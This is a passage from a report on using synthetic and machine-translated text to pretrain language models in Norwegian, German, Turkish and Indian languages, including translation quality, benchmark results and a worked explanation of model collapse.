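The human result is preliminary. Half of the judgements were for Swedish, and Spanish had only 20. If people had no preference, the web models would still win in at least five of six languages about 11% of the time by chance. But LLM judges can mistake translationese for normal writing, and people preferred the web models in all three languages that both comparisons covered. The only evidence about fluency in German comes from the LLM judge.

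The web text probably contained some translations too, so a comparison with purely native text could show a larger loss of fluency.

#### Norwegian idioms and quiz questions

Norwegian has an unusually good set of tests written by people. Idahl and colleagues used them to compare two models trained on web text with two trained on translations. The web models did better throughout training on NorIdiom, in which a model completes an idiom, and on quiz questions from the Norwegian public broadcaster. They led in both of Norway's written standards and on average across all 33 versions of the tests.

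A translator uses a Norwegian idiom only if something in the English text prompts it. English pages also contain little about Norwegian television, politics or local history. More translations of the same kind would therefore do little to fill these gaps.

The models trained on translated text did better late in training on Norwegian adaptations of two English tests of common sense and elementary science. Idahl and colleagues recommend combining translated and native text, because models learn different things from each. They didn't test such a mixture, so the best proportion is unknown.

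### German pretraining text

Developers have produced synthetic German on a similar scale, either by translating English or by having a model rewrite existing German pages.

#### Rewriting German pages

For *Aleph-Alpha-GermanWeb* (2026), Burns, Parcalabescu and colleagues used Mistral Nemo, an open model with 12 billion parameters, to rewrite German pages from FineWeb2. With five prompts, they generated simple versions, educational versions, summaries, questions with answers, and lists of facts. This produced 329 billion words of synthetic German.

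Each model had 1 billion parameters and was trained on about 84 billion tokens. The model trained on synthetic German did better on average than one trained on ordinary FineWeb2 pages. Much of its advantage came from MMMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. On HellaSwag, carefully selected human-written pages worked better than synthetic ones.

In a larger experiment, two models with 8 billion parameters were trained first on English, then on 60 billion words of German. The model trained on rewritten, synthetic German did better on these tests than the one trained on a mixture of human text from FineWeb2 and curated sources such as Wikipedia, books and parliamentary transcripts.

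All of these tests are German translations of English ones, and none measures how well the models write. A model trained on billions of words of questions and answers may also do well partly because the test format is familiar. Burns and colleagues raise this possibility and leave open whether training on synthetic text is merely "gaming" popular tests.

#### Translating English pages

For *KletterMix*, Kraus, Härle and colleagues (2026) translated a selected English collection into 725 billion tokens of German. They gave the model whole documents where possible, which avoided some of the problems of sentence-by-sentence translation. They split longer documents into passages and included part of the preceding passage's German translation in the prompt. Models trained on the translated text did better on German tests than models trained on established German collections.

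Kraus and colleagues scored a sample of the translations with COMETKiwi, a program that estimates translation quality by comparing the original with the translation. Scoring the whole collection this way would have taken too much computing power, so they trained a less demanding program to predict the scores from the German alone. It can detect repetition, strange characters and text in the wrong language. But it doesn't have the English original, so it can't determine whether *Den Hund beißt der Mann* ("the man bites the dog") should have been *Der Hund beißt den Mann* ("the dog bites the man").

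Burns and colleagues read some English-to-German machine translations and found "a high number of errors". They advise against training on large amounts of such text without rigorously checking its quality and naturalness. Kraus and colleagues reported good test results, which are compatible with this finding because their translations came from a different system and multiple-choice tests can miss many such errors.

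#### Why one German developer still wants native text

Aleph Alpha, the German company behind the rewritten pages, later wanted 4 trillion German training tokens, according to Hartel and Dürr's blog post *Sauerkraut, Not Burgers*. Six open German datasets contained at most 1.94 trillion, and almost a third of those came from machine translations by the two projects of Idahl and Kraus.

Hartel and Dürr found that translation with a language model usually produces correct grammar but sometimes renders English phrases too literally. Their example is "Drive safe!", which a model might translate as *Fahre sicher!* when a German would say *Komm gut an!* (roughly "arrive safely"). They are more concerned about the subject matter, because a German translation of a page about buying a house in Miami is still about Miami. Such pages are useful in moderation, but a model trained mostly on them learns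 to write German text that is largely about American life.

Rewritten German pages keep their German subject matter, and Aleph Alpha now counts about 1 trillion tokens of them. But rewriting adds no new knowledge, so the company uses synthetic text as a supplement and collects its own German pages from Common Crawl.

What a model learns from synthetic text depends on the source material. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a fully synthetic collection of almost 80 billion tokens, generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, with roughly a fifth of the text in languages other than English. When the largest model trained on it was asked about subjects from these articles, 82% of the checkable claims in its answers were correct, compared with 62% for subjects from other Wikipedia articles. The model declined to answer for 20% of the subjects from the source articles and 67% of the others.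 A collection like this could contain plenty of fluent German and still teach a model little about Germany, because English Wikipedia shaped the choice of articles.

### Turkish pretraining text

There is much less evidence for Turkish. Idahl and colleagues report no results for a model trained on their 116 billion tokens of translated Turkish. Their results for other languages suggest that such a model might do well on translated tests, but no comparison covered Turkish fluency or the use of suffixes.

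*ufakzeka-1* trained a Turkish model partly on synthetic text. The pretrained model chose the correct sentence in 92.4% of the minimal pairs in *TurBLiMP*. Two other Turkish models reached 95.3% and 98.2%, while Qwen2.5, a multilingual model with 494 million parameters, scored 70.0%. A small model can therefore learn a good deal of Turkish grammar from a mixture that includes synthetic text.

These scores don't show whether the synthetic text helped or hurt, because both of the better Turkish models have about five times as many parameters and each model was trained on different text. A useful test would be to train the same small model twice, once with the synthetic text and once with an equal amount of native Turkish in its place. *TurBLiMP* could then measure grammar, though native speakers would still have to judge whether the model's own Turkish sounds natural.

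### Writing directly or translating from English

A developer who wants new text in a small language can have a model write it directly, or have it write in English and then translate the result. Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025), in *BhashaKritika*, compared the two methods in ten Indian languages. Six open models produced texts both ways, and human raters scored them from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The table gives averages over the six models, calculated from the paper's scores:

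| Criterion | Written directly | Written in English, then translated |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and readability | 3.19 | 2.81 |
| Following the prompt | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Factual accuracy | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Suitable length | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Overall quality | 2.99 | 2.85 |

Five of the six models produced better grammar when they wrote directly in the target language, but texts written in English first and then translated were more often a suitable length. Grammar probably matters more for pretraining, because a developer can make up for short texts by generating more of them.

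Whether models did better writing directly in a language or translating from English depended on the model and the language. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 3.52 over the five criteria when it started in English and 3.19 when it wrote directly. Qwen 3's Gujarati score fell from 3.30 to 2.12 when it started in English. In Hindi, which had the best scores of the Indian languages in the study, five of the six models had a higher average when they started in English, but five had better grammar when they wrote directly. Manoj and colleagues chose translation for Kannada and direct writing for the other nine languages, though they also translated some of the Tamil text.

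They also tested which language to use for the two parts of the prompt, the source document and the instructions. On average over eight Indian languages, their automatic filter rejected 5.8% of the generated texts when both parts were in English, 6.6% when both were in the Indian language, and 4.8% when the document was in the Indian language and the instructions were in English. Native source documents may help by supplying local names and vocabulary, although a rejection rate is only a rough measure of quality.

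#### Training on the Indian texts

Manoj and colleagues continued training a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on a mixture that was 30% Indian-language text, using web text for one model and synthetic text for another. The model trained on synthetic text scored slightly higher on classifying sentiment (63.1% against 61.7%) and on choosing causes and effects (58.8% against 57.5%). It scored lower on recognizing paraphrases (73.6% against 78.2%) and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another (40.3% against 43.3%). The two losses are larger than the two gains, although the researchers call synthetic text an effective substitute.

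Another experiment started with a model trained from scratch on 15 billion tokens of Indian web text. One copy was then trained on the same text three more times, while another was trained on synthetic text. The two copies scored nearly the same, but almost all their scores were close to chance. Both scored about 50% on a paraphrase task with two possible answers, for example. The experiment therefore provides little evidence either way about synthetic text for languages with hardly any data.

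### Can a model learn from poor translations?

de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs*, had GPT-4o translate English speeches from the European Parliament into seven languages. Native speakers of five of these languages scored 100 sentences each from 0 to 100, with one to three people per language.

In Macedonian and Ukrainian, more than 92% of the sentences scored at least 80. In Basque and Icelandic, about 40% scored above 60 and 30% scored between 40 and 60. About 40% of the Georgian sentences scored below 40, a range the researchers call unacceptable, but they were scored by a single rater, who may have been unusually strict.

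The researchers then used the text to train existing translation models, OPUS-MT and NLLB. The table shows the change in chrF, which measures how closely a translation's sequences of letters match a human one on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Translation from English | OPUS-MT before training | Change in OPUS-MT | Change in NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macedonian | 64.5 | −2.5 | +2.2 |
| Ukrainian | 60.1 | −3.2 | +2.7 |
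| Basque | 55.0 | +0.7 | +4.3 |
| Icelandic | 52.0 | +1.8 | +5.0 |
| Georgian | 42.7 | +7.5 | +4.4 |

The poorly rated Georgian text improved OPUS-MT more than the text in any of the other four languages, while the excellent Macedonian and Ukrainian text made it worse. This is probably because OPUS-MT was already good at Macedonian and Ukrainian and had little to gain from a narrow collection of parliamentary speeches. Its Georgian was so weak that even faulty sentences improved it.

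A small model trained only on the synthetic Georgian scored 49.5, slightly better than NLLB's original 48.3, although NLLB has more than twenty times as many parameters. These results don't show that the new models write natural Georgian, because the test rewards wording similar to a reference translation and no one rated the new translations. The new models also learn from English sentences paired with translations, so the English can show what a garbled Georgian sentence was supposed to mean. A language model in pretraining doesn't have that English sentence.

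### Model collapse

Synthetic text may become more harmful when later models train on the output of earlier ones. Burns and colleagues summarize work by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who found that models gradually deteriorate if each one trains exclusively on text from the one before. This deterioration, called model collapse, affects rare words and expressions first.

Suppose that a word form makes up 1 in 100,000 words of native text, and a model trains on a sample of 100,000 words. The form should occur once on average, but the probability that it doesn't occur at all is

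$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text will never write a form that was missing from it. The next model, trained on 100,000 words from the first, can't learn the form either. If the form did survive, it can still be lost in the next sample. With $q_t$ as the probability that it has disappeared by generation $t$,

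$$q_{t+1} = e^{q_t - 1}, \qquad q_1 = e^{-1}$$

The middle column of the table follows from this formula. The last column assumes that half of each later sample is fresh native text:

| Generation | Form missing, generated text only | Form missing, half native text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 53% | 41% |
| 3 | 63% | 42% |
| 5 | 73% | 42% |
| 10 | 84% | 42% |

The form eventually disappears for good unless the training data includes native text. With native text, some samples still lack the form, but it can return in the next sample, so the loss stops growing after a few generations.

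Experiments support the same conclusion. Burns and colleagues, citing Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), report that adding synthetic data to real data, instead of replacing the real data, appears to avoid collapse. It remains unclear how much native text is enough, and the amount may differ between common words and rare idioms.

Real collections are also much larger than the sample in this example. Among the 42 billion Turkish words in FineWeb2, a form with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would occur about 420,000 times. Only forms that are hundreds of thousands of times rarer would be at similar risk. Turkish has many such forms, but a model that has learned the suffixes can rebuild a missing one. It can't rebuild a missing idiom this way, because an idiom's meaning doesn't follow from its parts.

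Variety can also shrink within a single generation. *It's All Training* reports that one large model produced a narrow range of questions even when the developers varied its instructions. They instead trained a separate model to write the questions and randomly varied the type, difficulty, style and imagined user.

Most of the pretraining collections discussed here start from text that people wrote, so they are only one step away from human writing. Later systems could add further steps by training on these collections. Idahl and colleagues warn that future translation systems may train on their corpus after it spreads across the web, and they label it as synthetic in the published data. This helps only if people who copy the text also copy the label.
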